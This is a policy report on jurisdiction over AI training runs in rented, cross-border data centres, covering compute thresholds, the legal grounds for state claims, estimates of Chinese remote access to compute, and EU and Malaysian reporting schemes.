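# Jurisdiction and responsibility for training compute in remotely operated data centres

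## The parties to a rented training run and the states that can claim authority

Training a large AI model usually takes weeks or months of computation on specialised chips. Many developers rent this computing capacity over a network from companies that run data centres. Under this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the supplier provides the machines and the customer runs its own software on them. The machines may be in a country where neither the developer nor the supplier has its headquarters.

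A government that wants information about a large training run, or wants to stop one, has to find a company that can provide the information or stop the run. It also needs a recognised claim to authority over that company or over the place where the machines are located. A rented run may involve half a dozen such companies, each with a different home government.

### The parties

Seven roles matter, and a single company often holds several of them.

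The owner of the building provides floor space, a grid connection, cooling and physical security. It maintains power and cooling during a training run but does not need to know what the machines compute. The owner of the chips may be a bank or leasing company that never sees them.

The operator runs the servers. It allocates machines to customers, replaces the ones that fail, maintains the network between them and meters use for billing. It can also start, limit or stop the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls such firms "compute providers" and argues that regulators should use them as intermediaries. It defines a provider as the legal entity, not the individual data centre, so a firm that runs sites in several countries counts as one provider.

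A reseller buys capacity from an operator and sells it on. It runs no machines, but it signs the contract with the end user, so the operator may have only the reseller's name in its records.

The customer rents the capacity from the operator or a reseller. The developer trains the model, or has someone train it. Its engineers write the code, choose the data, launch the job, restart it from a saved state when hardware fails, and copy out the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The customer and developer are usually the same firm, though one company in a group may sign the rental contract while another does the research. Either may have a parent company that takes no part in the run but may well decide whether to pay for it.

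One corporate group can also hold all seven roles. Heim and colleagues, who note that some AI firms manage their own data centres, count this in-house supply as compute provision too. Otherwise a large technology company could avoid its duties by calling the use internal and naming no customer.

The kind of contract determines how much of the machine the operator runs. In colocation, the customer brings its own servers and rents space, power and cooling. The customer, or a firm it hires, is then the operator, and the landlord has only crude means of interfering. In bare-metal rental, the operator supplies whole physical machines and the customer installs all the software, from the operating system up. In a managed cloud, the operator also runs much of the software that divides up the machines, schedules jobs and stores data.

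| | Colocation | Bare-metal rental | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the chips | Customer, or a firm that leases to it | Operator, or a firm that leases to it | Operator, or a firm that leases to it |
| Who runs the system software | Customer | Customer | Mostly the operator |
| How someone other than the developer can stop the run | Building owner cuts power or access | Operator switches off machines or network | Operator suspends the job or the account |

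IaaS covers bare-metal rental and the more basic managed services, but not colocation. Heim and colleagues instead choose which services to include by how freely the customer can use the hardware. They include some services that come with more software, and exclude those that only sell access to a finished model. The operator test depends on a separate question, which is whether having a power switch or a login counts as control in the legal sense.

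### Measuring the run

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that "compute" commonly means either hardware or the amount of calculation that goes into a task. Training compute has the second meaning. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed.

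A simple formula links the two:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak performance that chips achieve on useful work. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs.

The rest of the discussion uses one example. A developer from country A uses a reseller in country E to rent 40,000 H100s, which are data-centre processors from the American company Nvidia. The operator is headquartered in country D and keeps half the chips in country B and half in country C. The run lasts 120 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second.

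- Peak speed of all the chips: 40,000 × 989 × 10^12 = 3.956 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- Speed at 40% utilisation: 3.956 × 10^19 × 0.40 ≈ 1.58 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- Time: 120 days × 86,400 seconds = 10,368,000 seconds
- Total: 1.58 × 10^19 × 10,368,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The example splits a training run between two countries because this tests the law harder than a run in one. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large system required chips in the same physical place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes this clustering to the overhead of communication between chips, but allows that distant machines can still work as a single system. The example assumes a developer that has accepted that overhead.

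The total matters because governments have written compute thresholds into law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set one at 10^26 operations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The example run would cross that threshold on its 74th day. At utilisation below about 24%, the same chips could run for the full 120 days and stay under it. The number of chips and the length of the rental appear in the contract, and the peak speed appears in the manufacturer's specifications, but utilisation depends on what happens during the run.

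There is also some freedom in which compute to count, as Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data, and leave out earlier trials and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, counts compute from all activities meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The choice barely changes the total when later stages use little compute, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a review that put fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original training cost. But a developer that uses a lot of compute in those stages could be above a threshold under one definition and below it under another.

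Legislators use compute thresholds partly because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and they worry most about the most capable ones. They could test capabilities directly, but only once a model exists. A developer can estimate compute before training from the chips and the schedule, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the compute for a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold also spares universities, small firms and individual researchers.

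Sastry and colleagues add that chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. A large cluster is hard to hide because it draws a lot of power, and its owner can shut a user out. A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

Even so, compute is not a measure of danger. A specialised model can pose serious risks after modest training, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat a threshold as a filter for selecting models for closer scrutiny, and want a way to update it. A threshold also does not specify who has to report the run or which government should receive the report.

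### Making rules and enforcing them

In international law, jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, property and events. Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, separates the authority to lay down legal rules (prescriptive jurisdiction), the authority of courts to decide claims (adjudicative jurisdiction) and the authority to make people comply (enforcement jurisdiction). The difference between prescriptive and enforcement jurisdiction matters most for rented compute, because a state's rules can apply far beyond the places where its officials can enforce them.

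Much of the law here still goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether Turkey could try a French national over a collision on the high seas that had killed Turkish nationals. The court, split evenly until its president cast the deciding vote, held that no state may exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. That part remains good law. But the court also wrote as if states could legislate about events abroad unless a specific rule prohibited it. Kamminga rejects so broad a reading because states accept such laws only where the legislating state has a sufficient connection to the matter. Ryngaert reaches a similar view in *International jurisdiction law*, finding that in practice states look for a recognised ground that permits the claim.

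Country D, where the operator has its head office, can pass a law that obliges the company to report any run above 10^26 FLOP, including runs on machines in B. D's inspectors cannot enter the building in B and take the logs unless B consents, but they can act at home, for instance by fining the company or withdrawing a licence. An order given in D to retrieve records from a server in B is a harder case, and Ryngaert notes that the strict territorial rule on enforcement has come under pressure in cyberspace.

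A state that takes physical action in another state's territory without that state's consent still faces consequences. When Israel captured Adolf Eichmann in Argentina, the Security Council asked it to make reparation, although few doubted the gravity of the crimes it meant to try him for. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that develops and codifies international law, recalls the case in *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), an annex to its 2006 report.

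So a state with a strong claim to make rules may have little power to enforce them. B can send police to the servers. D can put pressure on the operator's management, and A can put pressure on the developer through its staff and bank accounts. A state with none of these within its borders depends on the cooperation of one that has them.

### The grounds for a claim

States can make rules on several grounds, four of which are relevant to a training run. Others, such as the universality principle for crimes like genocide, have little to do with renting chips.

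**Territory** is the most secure basis for a claim. The servers are housed, powered and run in B and C, so both host states can regulate them. In criminal law, states have long claimed jurisdiction over an offence when only one element of it, such as its beginning or completion, took place on their territory. By analogy, A might argue that the run began on its territory because the developer's engineers launched it from there. Ryngaert doubts claims that rest on a fleeting link, and gives the example of an American court that in 2013 accepted jurisdiction in a foreign-bribery case because emails had passed through a server in the United States. Twenty thousand chips running for four months are a far more substantial link. Country E has a weaker claim if its only link is the reseller, because it can regulate the reseller's business but no part of the run takes place on its territory.

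Under the **nationality** principle, a state may regulate its own nationals abroad, including companies, as Kamminga confirms. The principle gives A a claim over the developer and D a claim over the operator, wherever the servers are. Corporate structure complicates these claims, because Ryngaert describes states using the principle over firms incorporated locally, and a multinational often incorporates a separate subsidiary in each country where it works. The operator from D may therefore run its site in B through a company that has B's nationality. In 1982, when the United States barred non-American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, the European Community protested that it was regulating companies without US nationality for what they did outside the United States. The United States eventually suspended enforcement.

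The **effects** principle supports a claim by a state that hosts none of the parties, if conduct abroad has substantial effects on its territory. The classic statement of the principle comes from an American appeals court's 1945 decision against the Aluminum Company of America, and European authorities have since relied on it in competition cases against large technology firms. Kamminga finds no universal agreement on its exact content. It is also hard to apply to training, because an unreleased model on a server in B has hardly any effect elsewhere until someone sells, uses or steals it. A state with a large market can rely on territory instead, by attaching conditions to the sale of the model within its borders, much as the European Union has done with data protection.

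The **protective** principle covers threats from abroad to a state's essential interests, traditionally including coups, terrorism and counterfeit currency. A government might invoke it if it feared that a model would help an enemy attack its power grid. States accept that the principle exists, but Kamminga calls it an uncertain basis because the conditions for using it are poorly defined.

The International Law Commission accepts that several states may have jurisdiction over the same matter at once, and Ryngaert finds no formal hierarchy among these grounds, not even one that puts territory first. In the example, B and C can claim jurisdiction over the servers, D over the operator, A over the developer and E over the reseller, all with good legal grounds. If the developer has a parent company in yet another country, that state has a claim over the parent. Kamminga warns, though, that a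 claim is not automatically lawful because it fits one of the principles, and the Commission adds limits such as the duty not to intervene in another state's domestic affairs.

Overlapping claims do little harm when the rules are compatible, because an operator can file two reports. The conflict becomes serious when D demands a customer's name and B forbids the operator to disclose it. The Commission describes courts that decline to hold a party liable for conduct that the law of the territorial state compelled. Governments have also passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with a foreign measure. Several did so after the United States extended its Cuba sanctions to foreign firms in 1996. International law has no general rule for deciding which state's law prevails, so much depends on the link on which a law or treaty bases jurisdiction.

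Four such choices recur in rules on training compute:

- The location test assigns authority or duties by where the servers stand, which in the example means B and C.
- The operator test assigns them by who controls and operates the servers, and so leads to the company from D.
- The developer test places duties on whoever trains the model, wherever the servers stand.
- The headquarters test turns on where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters.

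## How much computing capacity is owned, run or rented across borders

All four tests would point to the same country if developers trained only at home, on servers run by domestic companies. How often the tests point to different countries is hard to measure, because no public register lists the world's AI chips with their location, operator and user. Researchers have estimated each from different data.

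A country can depend on foreigners for computing capacity at three levels. The servers its developers use may be abroad, a foreign company may run the servers inside the country, and the chips in the servers may come from a foreign vendor.

### Where the servers stand

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was an early attempt to count cloud chips by country. The researchers examined the websites and customer menus, as of October 2023, of three American cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), all of them large. They listed every cloud region, meaning a group of linked data centres in one area that a customer selects when renting, and noted which of Nvidia's main AI chips customers could rent in each.

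They found 187 regions in 39 countries, with Hong Kong counted separately from mainland China. Only 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. Of those 101, China had 27, the United States 22 and all other countries together 52.

China's lead disappears among regions with newer chips. Of the nine regions that offered the H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. The A100, from 2020, was available in 48 regions, including 18 in the United States and 9 in China. Thirteen countries had nothing newer than the V100, from 2017. Lehdonvirta and colleagues use the name "Compute North" for countries with capacity suited to training, "Compute South" for those whose chips are better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" for those with no public cloud AI capacity. If an A100 is the minimum for serious training,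 17 countries qualified.

The census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen H100s counts as much as one with tens of thousands. The researchers also interviewed ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies, but none would give chip quantities, which the companies treat as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, so the American lead in chips was probably larger than the lead in regions.

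The census also left out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies and private clusters. Malaysia shows how much the last two can matter, and how quickly the distribution of computing capacity can change. In the 2023 census, it had a single region, with V100s. Its southern state of Johor is the main location in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, ChinaTalk calculates that sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026. It considers the sites' tenants likely to be Chinese.

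### Who runs them

For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues listed 775 data centre projects outside the United States to find out who operates them. The projects span 123 countries and about $360 billion of investment, some of it in sites that had not yet been built. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, then checked the underlying news reports, government announcements and industry sources by hand. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

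They treated a company as an operator if it managed the site or sold cloud services from it, and gave it the nationality of its headquarters. They labelled well-known cloud companies as operators by default, and a researcher then checked each case. Firms that had only lent money or sold hardware did not count. This definition is close to the operator test, but not identical. The default list includes Equinix, an American company whose main business is colocation, so its customers may be the real operators at some of its sites.

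Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. The results depend heavily on whether one counts money or projects:

| Operator | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 48% | 56% | 18% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 5% | 0% | 8% |
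| Local company, outside China | 11% | 19% | 10% |
| Other foreign company | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Unknown | 36% | 25% | 53% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the investment. Other foreign companies run 12% of the projects, but their share of the investment rounds to zero because these projects are very small or rarely have a published price.

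Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of investment at about 53%, adding the American 48% and the Chinese 5%. This is slightly too high because most of the Chinese investment is in China. Chinese companies' sites in other countries make up only about 1% of the total, so the foreign-operated share is nearer 49%. About 15% is locally operated, and the rest is unknown.

The bigger problem is that the operator is unknown for 36% of the money. Depending on how much of that American companies ran, their share of the total could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. Where the operator is known, they account for about 75% of the money. The gap may partly reflect planned projects that had not announced an operator.

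The sample may also overrepresent government-backed schemes and famous firms, because the researchers' search question asked about "sovereign compute projects" and gave partnerships with large companies as one example. The researchers warn that some governments hide their computing projects, and that Chinese figures in particular are probably too low. A dollar also buys different amounts of computing in different countries.

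Considering only American and Chinese operators, the researchers found only American ones in 26 countries, only Chinese ones in eight, and both in five. A host state that wants an operator's cooperation may have to take US law into account in the first group and Chinese law in the second.

American companies operate projects that account for 56% of the investment in AI projects, but their share rises to 93% when owners, funders and hardware suppliers are also counted. At the third level, the chip vendor, an American company had designed the GPUs, the processors used for most AI training, in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify them. A country can therefore have the servers on its territory and a local company running them, and still rely on an American vendor for the next generation of chips.

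The review also estimates how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. It starts from a figure by the market analysts Synergy Research Group, who placed 54% of capacity inside the United States in 2025. To this it adds the American-operated part of the remaining 46%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Using the 56% share for AI projects gives about 80%. Both estimates are rough. Synergy's figure is for hyperscale data centres, the very large sites typical of the biggest cloud companies, but the review applies it to all computing capacity. The 48% comes from a different sample and is measured in money, some of it not yet spent. Richardson and colleagues think the total could be too high because of the missing Chinese data. It could also be too low, because any American companies among the unidentified operators would add to it.

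The 76% also combines two tests, with 54 percentage points depending on location and the other 22 on the operator's nationality. The figure measures possible legal claims, not the power to enforce them.

### Who uses them

Counts of computing capacity by location or operator do not show remote access, which is the use of chips over a network without possessing them. Almost all estimates of remote access concern China, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips there and wants to know how much capacity Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

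The estimates use a common unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed by an H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. ChinaTalk cautions that the unit ignores memory and software, which affect how useful a chip is.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard, which takes the figures from Nikkei Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, gives the quantities behind them:

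| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Total available to China | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Remote share | 22% | 32% |

The total covers four sources of supply: chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. The shares calculated from these figures are slightly below the rounded "quarter" and "third". On these numbers, rented capacity would supply about 43% of China's growth in 2027. Neither news report explains how the Institute estimated remote access, which is the hardest of the four to observe. The forecast also predates the United States rule of November 2026 that restricts such rentals, so remote access may never reach the forecast 2027 share.

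ChinaTalk's own model produced a similar estimate in November 2026, with remote access making up roughly a fifth of China's computing supply. The same newsletter had estimated more than a third in April, but the drop came with a new model, so it is weak evidence that Chinese companies were renting less. Two earlier ChinaTalk estimates, one based on chip supplies and the other on what Chinese models would need, had both put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Despite this agreement, ChinaTalk claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude, and named remote access as one of the two largest unknowns on the supply side.

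The rented share is higher when counting only capacity that could train the most advanced models, because large training runs need large clusters and rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters make up a third of this capacity, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. This share is more relevant to training compute, although capacity that could train a frontier model may instead be used to answer users' questions.

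Smuggling makes any such percentage less certain because it changes the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That range is wider than the Institute for Progress's total figure for remote access in 2026.

### Reported cases of training abroad

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* and Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* repeat the report without independent confirmation. The report relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the deployments, who said the Chinese companies leased Nvidia chips in countries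 such as Singapore and Malaysia from non-Chinese firms that owned and ran the sites. The practice grew after April 2025, when the US government tightened controls on a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. US rules at the time barred the export of the best chips to China but did not stop foreign data centres from renting them to Chinese customers.

The same sources described DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, as an exception that had stockpiled enough chips to train in China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has since cast some doubt on this by claiming, Business Standard reports, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. Even if he is right, his analysis cannot show where the training took place, because the companies could have rented the chips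 abroad or used smuggled ones in China.

There is other evidence that Moonshot depends on foreign servers, though none that ties a particular training run to them. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the company's operations who said that losing all overseas capacity could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a more specific but unconfirmed accusation that Moonshot trained partly on restricted chips in Thailand, along with the Chinese embassy's reply that the accusations against the company were entirely unfounded.

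Official and company disclosures are more reliable but reveal less about training. ChinaTalk reports that, according to a November 2026 disclosure from the US House of Representatives, ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The applications, which the US Commerce Department returned without action, show the capacity the two companies wanted to build rather than what they had.

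DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-form video platform. This is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to ChinaTalk. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped divert chips to China.

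There is good evidence that large Chinese companies have sought a great deal of computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and it is credible that some have trained leading models there. None of this evidence links a named model to a named building, an operator and an amount of training compute, which a regulator would need to know.

### The same chips under three counts

In the worked example, a count by location gives 20,000 chips each to countries B and C. A count by operator gives all 40,000 to D, and a count by user gives them all to A. Country E, where the reseller is based, gets none unless the count treats the customer named in the operator's contract as the user.

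According to the Institute for Progress's figures for 2026, China has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, and 4.6 million when compute its companies rent abroad is included, an increase of 28%. For 2027, including rented compute raises the total from 6 million to 8.8 million, an increase of 47%. The higher totals assume that foreign developers rent no compute in China, since any they rented there would have to be subtracted.

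The Johor sites count as Malaysian by location and, if ChinaTalk has identified the tenants correctly, mostly as Chinese by use. Who operates them is less clear. DayOne and its competitor Bridge Data Centres run the buildings, but if the tenants have colocation contracts, the sites would also count as Chinese by operator.

The United States' share is 54% when counted by location and 76% when American-run sites abroad are added. The 76% is not a pure count by operator, because it still includes any sites that foreign companies run in the United States. A count by user would subtract the American servers that foreign developers rent and add the foreign servers that American developers rent. None of the studies here measures either kind of rental.

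Cloud companies do not publish the number of chips in each region, and researchers could not name an operator for over a third of the investment outside the United States. The estimates for China do not separate chips used to train models from chips used to run them. There is also no comparable estimate of how much computing capacity developers from Europe, India or the Gulf rent abroad.

The suppliers are the most likely to know some of this. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, said that American cloud companies probably collected some information about their larger customers but had no binding duty to verify those customers' identities or disclose them to the government. The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds no sign that any provider tracking its Chinese customers' use shares the figure with the public or the US government.

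## The location test: duties set by the state where the servers stand

Suppliers may know who uses their machines, but a government needs legal grounds to make them disclose it. The location test relies on territory, the most secure of those grounds. The state where the servers stand decides what companies there must report, whatever their nationality.

### From the trigger to the host's powers

The test applies as soon as someone installs hardware of a certain kind or size in the country. The state does not first have to find out who owns the machines, who rents them or what they compute. Legislators can exempt small server rooms by setting a minimum for each site, such as a minimum electrical capacity or number of chips.

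The law must then place the duty on the company that runs the building, the operator of the servers or the importer of the chips. A large cloud company may be all three. In colocation, they are usually different firms. The company that runs the building knows how much power a tenant draws, while the tenant knows which chips it has installed and what it uses them for.

Host states already hold some useful records. Customs declarations can show how many chips arrived and who imported them, and grid contracts show how much power a site has reserved. Approval records can identify the first customers. According to w.media's *Malaysia tightens rules to prevent 'phantom' power demand by data centers*, new data centres in Malaysia need the consent of a government task force. The task force asks for proof of finance and for offtake agreements, in which customers commit to buying capacity. But the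 buyer may be a reseller, and the records do not cover customers who arrive after the approval.

If the host wants to know more, it can send inspectors to count the chips and compare serial numbers with the import papers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such visits could start immediately, whereas most of the methods they review need years of research. They would add cameras to check that declared chips stay in the building. To learn what the chips compute, inspectors also need the operator's logs or the developer's code.

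Cutting the power immediately stops a training run and the work of every other customer on the same supply. The developer loses only what it has computed since the last saved state. In the worked example, if B switched off its 20,000 chips, the developer could continue at about half speed on the 20,000 in C, provided it had a copy of the saved state there.

Seizing the chips stops the owner from moving them to another country, but the host state needs a basis in its own law and may owe compensation. Withdrawing a permit takes longer and most threatens a company that has just paid for a building. None of these measures recovers weights that the developer has already copied abroad.

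### Energy reporting in the European Union

The European Union already runs a reporting scheme based on location, though its purpose is energy efficiency. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power report every year to a European database. Installed IT power is the combined rated power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms.

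That threshold is low for AI training. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the H100's rated power as 700 watts, so about 714 of them reach 500 kW before counting any other equipment. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 11 years to perform 10^26 operations. Each site in the worked example has 14 MW of H100s and would have to report if B and C were EU members.

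The duty falls on the "data centre operator". In a colocation centre, the regulation treats the landlord as the operator, even though the tenants run the servers. The landlord may collect figures from tenants through an anonymous internal system, and so may never learn which tenant supplied which figure. Where one company provides both the building and the servers, that company has the duty.

The operator reports the site's name, owner, location, type and opening date. It also gives figures for the previous calendar year, including installed IT power, floor area, water use, total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment. The form has no field for tenants, the number of GPUs or the kind of work done there.

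Two other reported figures, server capacity and network traffic, are of little help. Operators take server capacity from manufacturers' performance ratings or estimate it by methods such as looking up a server's central processor by part number, but the total does not show how many AI chips a site has. A training run split between B and C would send data between the sites for months, but the operator reports only yearly totals of traffic in and out, not where the data went. Even these totals may disappear. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a March 2026 draft of amendments, would have deleted the traffic figures.

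Yearly energy use is also a poor guide to a single training run. During a 120-day run at rated power, the GPUs at one of the example's sites would use about 40 GWh. If other customers kept them equally busy for the rest of the year, the GPUs would account for about 123 GWh of the operator's reported total, which would not separate the run from the other work.

The figures also arrive late. For a run that lasts from January to April 2027, the operator's report is due by 15 May 2028, more than a year after training ends.

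Each member state sees only the data for sites on its own territory, while the Commission sees all of it. Both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. If B and C were member states, only the Commission would have both reports, and they would not show that the two sites had worked on the same model.

Amendments that the Commission published in September 2026 will make some of the information public if they pass two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council. The first electronic labels are expected by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). The Greek trade outlet InfoCom reports in *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) that the labels will grade each site's energy and water efficiency but not disclose its total electricity use. Sites that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt.

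Audits of the reported figures will not be mandatory soon. Under the July 2026 draft, as Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes it, the Commission would consider partial certification or auditing in a review due by the end of 2028.

For an AI regulator, the database is therefore mainly a list of large sites with a contact at each. That is a useful starting point, but the regulator would probably need new legal authority to use it because of the confidentiality rules and the scheme's energy purpose.

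### Malaysia's plan to count chips

Malaysia is considering a scheme that would be more relevant to training because it would cover GPU numbers. On 12 November 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, said data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know each site's location, its operator and the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) behind it, according to *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), which relays the national news agency Bernama.

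The plan is not yet law, and reports differ on how firm it is. Bernama reported that the government had decided to legislate, whereas *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says it was considering a law and describes the disclosures as expected of companies planning new sites. The government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

Johari's main concern was re-export. He said that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then shipped them out again. In a written reply to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, he later narrowed the plan so that operators will have to declare only GPUs that are subject to US export controls (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026). Malaysia would thus apply a location test to a list of goods that the US government writes and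 can change.

The example's H100s are on that list, so B would learn that 20,000 of them had arrived. B could then calculate that they could perform at most about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in a year if they ran continuously at peak speed, or about 2.5 × 10^26 at 40% utilisation. B could also use the count to rule out smaller sites, because a site needs about 8,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations within a year at 40% utilisation.

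Scher and Thiergart propose a similar screening step but warn that developers could evade it by splitting a run across several smaller sites. The same problem arises in the worked example with only two large sites, because each half of the run comes to about 8.2 × 10^25 operations and neither host state would find a run above 10^26 on its own territory.

An import count also misses chips that leave after they arrive. Power use offers a rough check, since a site that declares 20,000 GPUs but draws almost no electricity warrants an inspection. However, Tom's Hardware calls it "virtually impossible" to determine the number of chips from power use alone. GPUs with a combined rating of 14 MW could be 20,000 H100s or 14,000 of the newer B200s, which are rated at 1,000 watts each. Both models may not draw their rated power in use, and the share of power that goes to cooling and other equipment varies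 from site to site.

Low consumption may also have an innocent explanation. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *马国拟定数据中心自行供应水电条例* (2026) that by August 2026 Malaysian data centres were using 1,374 MW of the 2,346 MW they had contracted for, or 58.5%. Malaysia plans to charge operators for capacity they reserve but do not use. That would at least make it more expensive for an operator to sell a data centre's chips and pretend that it is still running.

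Tom's Hardware argues that reliable checks would require physical audits or a way to track individual processors. Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers or whether officials would visit. Working out what the chips are doing would be harder still. Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to hide the training, though temporary access to the code might help.

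Malaysia also introduced controls in 2025 on the export, transit and transhipment of advanced AI chips of US origin. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* notes that these may leave a gap because, on a plain reading, companies must give 30 days' notice only if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The law firm could not yet tell whether the ministry would demand notice in other cases.

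| Fact about the run | EU energy reporting | Malaysia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the site | Yes | Yes |
| Company that runs the building | Yes | Yes |
| Company that runs the servers | Only if it also runs the building | Large cloud companies; unclear for other tenants |
| Number of AI chips | No | Imports subject to US controls |
| Electricity use | Yearly total | Yes, but interval not announced |
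| Customer | No | Ministry has begun to collect this |
| Developer, if not the customer | No | Not announced |
| Training compute | No | No |

### Why enforcement favours the host

A legislator could add the missing fields to either scheme. The argument for making the host state responsible is that it is in the best position to act once it has the information. B's order to disconnect the machines works even if the developer is a shell company with no staff, or if the operator's home state refuses to cooperate. If neither company obeys its own government, B and C can still physically stop the computation.

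The location test also applies the same rule to every customer in the building. A state that regulates only its own companies has to trace them through subsidiaries and resellers. The host state can start with the machines and require whoever runs them to explain what they are being used for.

A company cannot move a data centre once it is built, which strengthens the host state's bargaining position. The chips are easier to move, but removing thousands of them interrupts training and attracts customs scrutiny.

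These advantages help the host stop a run, but they are of little use if it does not know which run to stop. Recent evidence from Malaysia suggests that identifying the run is harder than stopping it.

### Missing information, weak leverage and mixed incentives

In November 2026 the ministry had no details from operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that this was understandable because operators had not previously had to disclose this information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation companies in particular may know little about who ultimately uses the capacity. In the worked example, B could require the operator to disclose its contracts and still find only the name of the reseller from E.

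The case of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, shows how this affects enforcement. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected chip diversion. The ministry described Speedmatrix as a tenant that had brought in its own servers and AI chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. On 12 November, Johari said that the government had no plans to investigate, and that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the GPUs for its own use in data centres.

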